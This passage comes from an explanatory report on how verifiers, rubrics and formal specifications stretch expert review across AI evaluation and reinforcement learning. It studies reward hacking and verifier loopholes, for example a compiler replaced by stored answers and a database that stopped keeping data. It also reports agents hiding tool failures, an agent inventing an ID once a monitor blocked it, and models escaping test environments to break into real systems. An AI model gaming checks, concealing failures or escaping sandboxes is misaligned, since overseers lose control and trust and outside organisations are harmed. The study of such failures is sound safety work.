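- The Implementer's prompt was interpretive. It told the model to reason about what the trial's designers intended and to infer a number where the text implied one.

Two readers can both follow their instructions and still record different criteria for the same trial. If the trial is open to "adults with obesity", a literal reader might record no limit on BMI, while an interpretive reader might require a BMI of at least 30.

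The table gives the results, leaving out documents for which a model failed to produce usable output.

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | Contradicted each other | One missed a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

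GPT-4.1 mini disagreed with itself on about 40% of the documents, but ambiguity doesn't explain all of that disagreement. The different prompts must account for some of it, and plain errors account for more. In one document, the Specifier required patients to be at least 18 and the Implementer required them to be under 18, which is hard to explain as two reasonable readings. The outcomes also vary by chance. When Maji ran the whole experiment three times, only 72% of documents had the same outcome each time with GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, and 51% with the newest pair.

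The study also can't establish which model was right, because no clinician supplied correct answers. The newest pair combined two different models, and Maji didn't test either in both roles, so the pair's low score doesn't show that better models are worse at this task. Better models might disagree more if they follow the two prompts more closely. A clearer test of ambiguity would give both models the same prompt and have clinicians review the disagreements.

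The most useful result may be that agreement fell as documents got longer. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, agreement was 79% for documents with one to three numerical limits, 53% for those with four to seven, and 15% for those with eight or more, although only 13 documents were in the last group. Small differences add up quickly because full agreement requires a match on every limit. If two readers had an independent 89% chance of agreeing on each limit, they would fully agree on 79% of documents with two limits, 56% of those with five, and 31% of those with ten. Even with a fairly reliable translator, a long document will probably need some correction before an expert can approve the whole set of rules.

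Agreement can also be misleading. In one document the models used different names for the same measure of sleep apnoea, so the comparison covered only BMI, and the study counted the document as agreement. *Time as Structure* (2026) points out more generally that two formal versions containing the same misread date will agree and both be wrong. This limits double formalization as an audit method, although a disagreement can still show an expert where to look.

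### Checking a chatbot against company policy

Amazon sells a service that applies this strategy to written policies. Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock platform, test a chatbot's answers against rules taken from a document such as a company's leave policy. A language model first turns the document into variables, such as an employee's months of service, and logical rules that connect them. Someone at the customer's organisation who knows the policy then reviews and corrects the rules and tries them on sample questions.

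When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. Suppose employees qualify for unpaid leave after 12 months of service, and the chatbot tells someone with 14 months that they qualify. The solver can confirm this, but it can't determine whether "service" includes an earlier period of employment unless the policy's owner has specified this in the rules.

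Amazon advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" when it made the service generally available in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025) reports soundness above 99% for the underlying approach, meaning it very rarely certified an invalid answer. The approach translates each answer several times and compares the results, which makes false acceptances rarer but also leaves some correct answers uncertified. The figure comes from the company's own benchmarks, so each customer still has to check how well the rules match its own policy.

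The expert's work barely increases with the number of answers, because one reviewed policy can cover any number of conversations. The expert's work does increase with the number and length of policies, and with how often they change.

### Turning a user's instructions into constraints on an agent

An AI agent receives new instructions from its user for every task, so no expert can review a policy in advance. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write the constraints. A model breaks the user's request into simple questions and answers them from the record of what the agent did. The system then writes the answers and constraints in Dafny, and a solver gives the verdict.

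In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and adds that, if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The system checks two constraints:

- total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true;
- if there is a flight, hotel start ≥ arrival: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false.

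The system correctly rejects the booking, but the second constraint is too weak. The user wanted the hotel stay to start *on* the arrival day, so the constraint should use "=" instead of "≥". It would currently accept a stay that started four days after the user landed. Even this short example contains an incomplete specification, which the solver cannot detect.

Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over language models that judge the agent's record directly. The table averages their results over seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge in every case.

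| Benchmark | Model alone | Model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Following the user's constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Concealing failure | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

For most of this testing, the verdict treated as correct was the majority vote of three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with other models.

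The benchmark on concealing failure has more reliable labels, because the researchers deliberately broke the agents' tools. In one task, an agent was asked to summarise a document it couldn't open, and it wrote a detailed memo without mentioning the problem. FormalJudge flags an agent if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. On this benchmark, a judge with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate when evaluating agents ten times its size.

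The result is impressive, but the researchers had written the 15 questions and the rules for combining them to fit this kind of deception. They already knew what to look for, which is a large part of writing a specification. The gain probably comes less from the solver than from asking narrow questions and deciding in advance what the answers imply, since a few lines of ordinary code could combine the model's answers in the same way. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language models, which sometimes break down the request wrongly or misread the agent's record.

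In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that models usually write well-formed specifications but often get the meaning wrong. On a benchmark of planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best specially trained model got 34.2% right.

Dantas and colleagues give these percentages their lowest certainty rating because they come from a single benchmark. The percentages are also old, and models have since become much better at translating textbook mathematics. They would probably do much better on planning problems too, but better translation can't recover a condition that the user never stated.

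### Rubrics when no formal rule exists

Many expert judgments don't reduce to a formula. A doctor can tell whether medical advice is clear, suitably cautious and right for a particular patient, but nobody can define "suitably cautious" in Dafny. The usual fallback is a rubric, an expert-written list of things a good answer should or shouldn't do. A language model then decides whether an answer meets each item.

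OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) is a large example. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors helped to write 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum it could earn. Suppose a rubric has three items:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 |
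| Asks what medicines the user takes | +4 |
| Recommends a dose without asking the user's age | −6 |

A reply that meets the first and third criteria earns 4 of a possible 14 points, or 29%.

Rubrics let experts specify things that no formal language can express, without learning to code, but they lack the guarantee that a proof checker provides. A proof checker's kernel applies fixed rules to each step, while a model has to interpret each rubric item and can make mistakes or be misled by a persuasive answer. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. That is reasonable performance, but doctors often disagree, so it is far less reliable than a proof checker. Adding up points can also let several minor strengths outweigh a serious fault, unless the experts make that fault an automatic failure.

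Rubrics also do less to keep expert hours flat. HealthBench has roughly ten criteria per conversation, most of them specific to that conversation. Once doctors have written them, a machine can grade any number of replies to the same question, but a new question needs new criteria, so *w* rises with the number of questions. General criteria, such as "recommends emergency care when the symptoms call for it", can be reused across questions but leave more to the grader's judgment. When developers use rubrics as training rewards, the grader's mistakes matter more, because a model may learn to exploit them.

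### Proving an AI system safe

The most ambitious version of the strategy would specify what it means for an AI system to be safe and prove that the system meets the specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
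- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability. For a system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would describe power flows, demand and equipment failures. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within a certain range. The verifier would then try to prove that

*P*(the frequency leaves the range) ≤ *ε*

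where *P* is the probability according to the world model and *ε* is a very small number that people have chosen. As with the no-crash proofs, people would have to check the model and the specification, but not the reasoning in between.

Critics object that nobody agrees on how to define harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) note in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that philosophers have proposed several definitions and that none handles all the known counterexamples. Their own definition is mathematically precise, but it compares what happened to a person with a default outcome that someone has to choose. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that halves the patient's pain when a better drug would have ended it. The doctor has helped the patient if the default is no treatment, and harmed them if the default is the best available treatment.

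Andrew Dickson (2024) raises a separate objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which is that a proof covers only the world model, and nobody has a model of the human body or of society accurate enough to prove much about the threats that worry people most. If the model leaves out how a system does harm, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

Proponents reply that a safety specification can rule out particular outcomes, such as a grid failure, that are easier to describe than harm in general. It can also be deliberately strict where the line between safe and harmful is unclear. A world model can also include uncertainty about its own accuracy, so that a system may act only if the action is safe under every plausible version of the model.

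This reply is convincing for systems with a limited job. For example, the physics of an electricity grid is well understood, and engineers already agree on many of its safety limits. The reply is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, which could cause harm in ways that nobody thought to list. A stricter specification would catch more of these harms, but it would also forbid more useful work.

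In an experiment that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor checked the actions of customer-service agents and blocked up to 94% of those that broke the rules. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agents often tried another, such as inventing a customer's identification number. The experiment used two fairly small models, so stronger agents may do better, and nobody has replicated its exact figures.

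## Reusing one verifier across many reinforcement learning attempts

A verifier can help train an AI system as well as check its finished work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A training run can include millions of attempts, far more than people could grade. One expert-written verifier can score them all, but the model also learns from the verifier's mistakes.

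### The training loop

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a check such as a proof checker or a set of tests, and not from people's ratings. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round of a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), into four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt is a rollout.
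2. The verifier scores each rollout, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. This gives the rollout's "advantage".
4. The software adjusts the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

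Suppose two of eight rollouts pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), a model writes a complete Lean proof and receives the full reward only if Lean accepts it. The same rule applies to every theorem, and nobody has to show the model a correct proof or explain what went wrong.

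### Expert minutes per rollout

Suppose a training run has *T* tasks and *k* rollouts per task. If an expert spends *H* hours on one verifier that serves every task, the expert time per rollout is *H*/(*T·k*) hours. If each task needs its own verifier, which takes *h* hours, the total is *T·h* hours, or *h*/*k* per rollout regardless of the number of tasks.

The table compares these costs for 10,000 tasks with 320 rollouts each, or 3.2 million rollouts in total. It uses the earlier illustrative figures of 80 hours for a specification and 2 hours to read an output, plus an assumed 2 hours for each task's test suite.

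| Method | Total expert time | Expert time per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier for all tasks | 80 hours | 0.0015 minutes (0.09 seconds) |
| One test suite per task | 20,000 hours | 0.375 minutes (22.5 seconds) |
| Reading every rollout | 6.4 million hours | 120 minutes |

With either kind of verifier, adding rollouts doesn't require more expert hours, but adding tasks does unless the verifier is shared.

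Most verifiers still need something specific to each problem. Lean's kernel can check a proof of any theorem, but each theorem needs a formal statement. An answer checker compares a model's final answer with the correct one, so it needs an answer key for each problem, although textbooks and competitions supply many of these. Tan used one Dafny verifier to train models on many programming tasks, but each task had its own specification. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited weak specifications. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and changed the training method, the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

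Writing even one formal statement can take a lot of expert time. Tan notes that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a result in advanced mathematics, a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoided most of this work by using a language model to write the statements. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the model turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then practised proving them, with Lean checking the proofs. Reviewing each statement for one minute would have taken an expert 1.3 million hours, or more than 600 years of full-time work.

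Training didn't require that review, because a mistranslated statement can still be useful practice. Bad translations can waste computing time or produce trivial problems, but the kernel still accepts only valid proofs. Weak specifications were a bigger problem in Tan's programming tasks, because a program could satisfy one and earn the reward without doing what the description required.

AlphaProof could also train on a single hard problem by generating variants of it and practising on those. This required no new verifier because the same kernel checked every proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as inspired by AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

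Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the standard of a silver medallist. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two later Lean systems that each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students.

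### What training environments cost

Outside mathematics, a model often needs somewhere to work, such as a copy of a website or a code repository. Developers call this an environment. Each task in it has a prompt and a grader, which is usually an automatic verifier. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in the industry about what these cost:

| Item | Typical price |
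|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task and its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |

The price for simple copies comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 environment with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task. Coding environments more often contain a single task, so their cost is spread over fewer tasks.

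These prices include quality control and the seller's profit, so at an illustrative $100 an hour, $200 to $2,000 would pay for at most 2 to 20 expert hours per task. Spread over 320 rollouts, that is about 20 seconds to 4 minutes per rollout. This is much less time than reading the rollouts would take, but the total still rises with every new task.

Much of the work is review and repair, the *v* and *m* of the earlier formula. One founder told Barber and Denain that graders need "many many iterations" to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. Another said finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling quality. If no rollout passes, someone may have to attempt the task without seeing the solution to confirm it is possible.

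Careful review of training tasks can pay for itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells these tasks, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each one. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that saving money on tasks is therefore a false economy. The company benefits from that conclusion, but the argument is sound if its estimate is roughly right, since a flawed $200 task could waste more than ten times its price in computing.

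### Random errors and the ranking of models

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* (false acceptance) and rejects a right one with probability *b* (false rejection). Right answers that pass contribute *p*(1 − *b*) to the average reward, and wrong answers that pass contribute (1 − *p*)*a*. The expected reward is therefore

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

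With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.1, this is 0.05 + 0.85*p*. A model that is right 10% of the time earns 0.135 on average, and one that is right 20% of the time earns 0.22. In general, if two models have success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, their expected rewards differ by

(1 − *a* − *b*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, the better model gets more reward, so the verifier still ranks the models correctly. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the reward can't distinguish between them. If *a* + *b* is above 1, wrong answers get more reward than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

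Rad and colleagues derive the same threshold for GRPO. In their simplified model of training, random errors below the threshold change only the speed of learning, not the final accuracy. If 1 − *a* − *b* is 0.5, for example, they estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

### Most accepted answers can still be wrong

A verifier that ranks models correctly may still be a poor guide to individual answers. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

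*p*(1 − *b*) / (*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*)

The table uses the same error rates, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.1.

| Model's success rate (*p*) | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

If 1% of attempts succeed, a thousand attempts contain 10 right answers, and the verifier accepts 9 of them. It also accepts about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

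Training can still work in these conditions because it averages over many rollouts, and each right answer is much more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one. But anyone who uses the accepted answers directly will get mostly wrong ones. That includes developers who collect successful rollouts for a model to imitate, which Barber and Denain report is a common use of environments.

False acceptances can also make an impossible task look merely difficult. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to pass each task at least 2% to 3% of the time. With a 5% false acceptance rate, a task that no model can do would meet that minimum.

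*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. On competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Both checkers' error rates are well within the limit for training. But if the model being trained were right 10% of the time, every answer the rule-based checker accepted would be right, compared with about 22% of those the language model accepted.

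### Experiments with random errors

Some experiments support the simple theory. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards on mathematics problems, which reduces 1 − *a* − *b* to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from about 5% accuracy to 72%, within four points of its result with correct rewards. However, Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

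The way errors are distributed across rollouts also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short Python problems and tested several ways of adding errors. When they reversed the scores of a whole group of rollouts together, the final result was within one percentage point of error-free training at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the losses could be larger. When they reversed the scores of individual rollouts, a 10% error rate lowered the best result by 3.6 points, but they ran that test only twice.

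Reversing every score in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the correct updates from the other 80% still outweigh the reversed ones. Reversing individual scores also changes the group's average and spread, which distorts the comparison between rollouts. The expected reward is the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same result for both.

Random errors can also lower the accuracy a model eventually reaches. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and training settles where the reward for further improvement no longer outweighs that penalty. Errors weaken the reward signal, so training settles closer to the original model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with this penalty, errors make the result strictly worse no matter how long training lasts. Rad and colleagues'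 more optimistic result assumes no such penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that the losses in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the errors.

Even random rewards, which should teach a model nothing, can raise its score. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which such rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, possibly because the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to details of the training algorithm, and the question remains open. In any case, a higher score after training is weak evidence that the verifier was good.

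### Errors that repeat

The formula treats errors as independent, but most real verifiers make the same mistake every time. For instance, if an answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects the right answer on every rollout.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a dataset that researchers had used to show that models could learn from entirely wrong answer keys. At least 16% of the keys were in fact right. Training on only the wrong keys produced a model 8 to 10 points less accurate than training on correct keys. The wrong keys were the same model's earlier mistakes, so training rewarded it for errors it was already prone to. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, likewise find that a wrong key affects training only if the model can produce an answer that matches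 it.

Mistakes by human annotators did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 tasks from a popular dataset in which a model turns questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it, so the repair took expert time for every task.

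In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that weak test suites did much less harm. Zhang trained copies of a small model on the same 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or about 105 tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The model seems to have kept making its existing mistakes without learning to make them more often. This may not hold for larger models or much longer training.

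Zhang also found an inexpensive way to show experts where to look. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each task, and software flagged those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. The flagged solutions predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the predicted problem.

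One fault in a shared verifier can affect thousands of tasks. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four versions of widely used mathematics checkers on correct answers written in different ways, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that the versions accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

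A repair to a shared verifier also applies to every task that uses it. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. It proposes using a small language model to recheck the answers a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step.

Models can sometimes adapt to false rejections even if the checker is not fixed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a checker reject correct arithmetic answers that used a common mathematical format. The model learned to avoid the format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker. Repeated false acceptances are more dangerous. Even if they are rare when training begins, a model that learns to trigger them can stop improving or get worse.

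## Whether stronger optimizers need more complete specifications

How complete a specification has to be may depend on who or what is working to it. An omission can cause no trouble for years while people do ordinary work, because nobody tries the strange outputs it would allow. A system that tries a million outputs and keeps the best-scoring one may well try them. If so, experts will have to keep adding to their specifications as AI systems get stronger, and the repair hours, *m*, will not settle at a fixed total.

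### How a search finds a rare loophole

A loophole is a way to satisfy a specification without doing what the expert wanted. If a share *q* of attempts hit one, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts include at least one hit is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table shows this chance when one attempt in 100,000 hits the loophole.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one hit | Expected hits |
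|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |
| 3,200,000 | almost 100% | 32 |

A team that tested this specification on 1,000 outputs would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The last row matches the example training run in the previous section.

Rates this low do occur. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs by Anthropic's Claude models. In three of them, a model doing a security exercise got onto the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered a real organisation's systems, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. That is about one run in 47,000, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three.

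Whether an optimizer keeps a loophole it has found depends on the scoring. If the verifier only passes or fails outputs, and legitimate work also passes, exploiting the loophole gives no advantage. If the score has no upper limit, as with speed, an output that exploits the loophole can outscore all legitimate work, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring output will then select it.

Training can then make the loophole common. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight exploits it. If the other seven fail, that rollout's advantage under GRPO is about 2.65. If four of the others solve the task correctly, all five get an advantage of only about 0.77. Training therefore reinforces a loophole most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet do properly. If each round doubled the odds of exploiting the loophole, 17 rounds would take it from one attempt in 100,000 to more than half of all attempts.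 Random verifier errors don't grow like this, because they have no pattern for the model to learn.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites two results that fit this account. In one, reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited flawed tasks from 0.6% to 13.9%. In the other, training a model on examples, 1% of which showed cheating, was enough to cause severe cheating in later reinforcement learning.

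### The theory of incomplete goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when omitting something from a goal is bound to do harm. In their model, a person values *L* features of the world, but the goal they give an AI system includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). The system keeps improving the features in its goal, within physical limits.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of users' engagement (*B*), the variety of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). The true value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Because users' attention is limited, *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² can't exceed 100. Well-being and variety are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise *A* + *B*. The table shows one illustrative path.

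| Stage | *A* and *B* (each) | *C* and *D* (each) | Score (*A* + *B*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimization | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong optimization | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the incomplete goal works well, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. Later the same goal does harm, and gaining the last 0.14 points of score lowers true value by 1.86 points. Designers who tested only a weak optimizer that stopped at the second row would have had no reason to change the goal.

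Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every feature missing from the goal is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could give up a little more of that feature and use the freed resources to raise its score. Under two further conditions, every incomplete goal eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, whatever algorithm the system uses. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, so that nothing can improve forever without a downside. Second, at least one missing feature must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

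The proof assumes that the system optimizes without limit and that the features compete for the same resources. Many real tasks involve far less optimization, and some omitted features don't compete with the goal. The theorem also doesn't predict how much optimization it takes before the harm begins, which an expert would most like to know.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a related result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call a proxy (a score that stands in for the true goal) unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. If the system may behave in any way, including random mixtures of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two scores never varies. This is because both expected scores are linear functions of how often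 each situation arises, and unless two linear functions point in the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other.

Useful unhackable proxies do exist if the system has only a finite list of permitted behaviours. This is a reason to limit what a system can do, as well as to improve the proxy used to score it. The theorem shows only that a harmful "improvement" is available, and a weak system may never find it.

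### Early experiments

Two studies from 2022 tested whether stronger systems find such improvements. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained systems of different strengths on flawed rewards in several simulations. In one, a traffic simulation, the true goal was short journeys but the reward was for high average speed. Larger networks learned to stop cars from joining the motorway, which kept the traffic already on it moving fast. In several cases the true score dropped suddenly as systems became more capable, so tests on weaker systems would have given little warning.

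In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large language model's ratings in place of human judgment, trained smaller models to imitate those ratings, and then optimized a language model's answers against the imitations. As optimization continued, the large model's rating of the answers rose and then fell, much as in the table above. More accurate imitations delayed the fall. Increasing the size of the model producing the answers did not seem to make it over-optimize more.

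### More search and better models

SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, also finds that more search and a better model have different effects. It gives coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents can run a visible set of tests that check each feature separately. A hidden set tests the same features in combination, which the written description already requires to work. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

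Agents based on every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, but even the best had some. Extra search helped less. The typical gap remained as agents took more steps, and the largest gaps grew in several settings.

One run shows how a search can reject an honest program. The task was to write a C compiler, and the search program AIDE kept the candidates that did best on the visible tests:

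| Candidate | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A real compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A 2,900-line table of stored answers | 97% | 0% |

The agent had run the test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results. Its own "compiler" recognised each test and printed the saved answer. AIDE had found a real compiler earlier in its search but chose the table of saved answers because it scored higher. With less search, the team would have ended up with a better program.

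Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database, for example, could join two tables and could group rows, but could not group the rows of a joined table. An agent that tried its best and failed would produce the same gap, so "reward hacking" is too broad a label for much of what SpecBench measures. Greater skill may account for most of the stronger models' advantage.

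The gap was also larger on larger tasks. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer programs have many more combinations of features, but the number of visible tests hardly grew. This matters for keeping expert hours flat because a test suite that is adequate for a small program may be far too weak for a large one.

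### Loopholes in scoring code

Even world-class experts leave loopholes when they write short checks. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and a scoring program written by people to select which versions to keep. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple example in which the program proposes the centres of some circles and the score is the radius that the arrangement allows. Nothing else in the loop depends on geometry, so the scoring program has to specify the whole problem.

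Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the 67-problem project, wrote on his blog that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the scoring code. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The scoring program accepted distances that agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the program couldn't tell the distances apart. Tao reports that designing checks without such loopholes took considerable human effort. One remedy was to replace rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, which prevents tricks that rely on rounding.

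An optimizer can violate a requirement so obvious that nobody wrote it down. Krentsel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had an AI system speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The system produced a version that was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the values. The benchmark generated its values predictably from a starting number, or seed, so the program kept only the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it.

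Krentsel and colleagues trace this to two faults. The requirements left out the rule that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, and the test data was predictable, unlike real data. Random test values would have exposed this trick, but they would not have supplied the missing requirement, so the database could still have failed in some other way the tests didn't cover. A human engineer would probably have rejected the fast version at once, because everyone knows a database is supposed to store data.

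The group's finished system includes an AI auditor that looks for such tricks and turns them into new tests. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) reports that the system built a database for each of 18 specifications, and all 18 databases passed both the original tests and the auditor's. They were also faster than the best existing databases, by up to 4.6 times. Without this system, Claude Code either cheated or produced a slower database.

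Some loopholes are open only to very capable systems. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity benchmark in an environment meant to have no internet access. According to Krentsel and colleagues, it exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's answers. The task never required the model to find the answers inside the environment, an omission that would have been harmless with a model that couldn't break out.

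### When no honest solution exists

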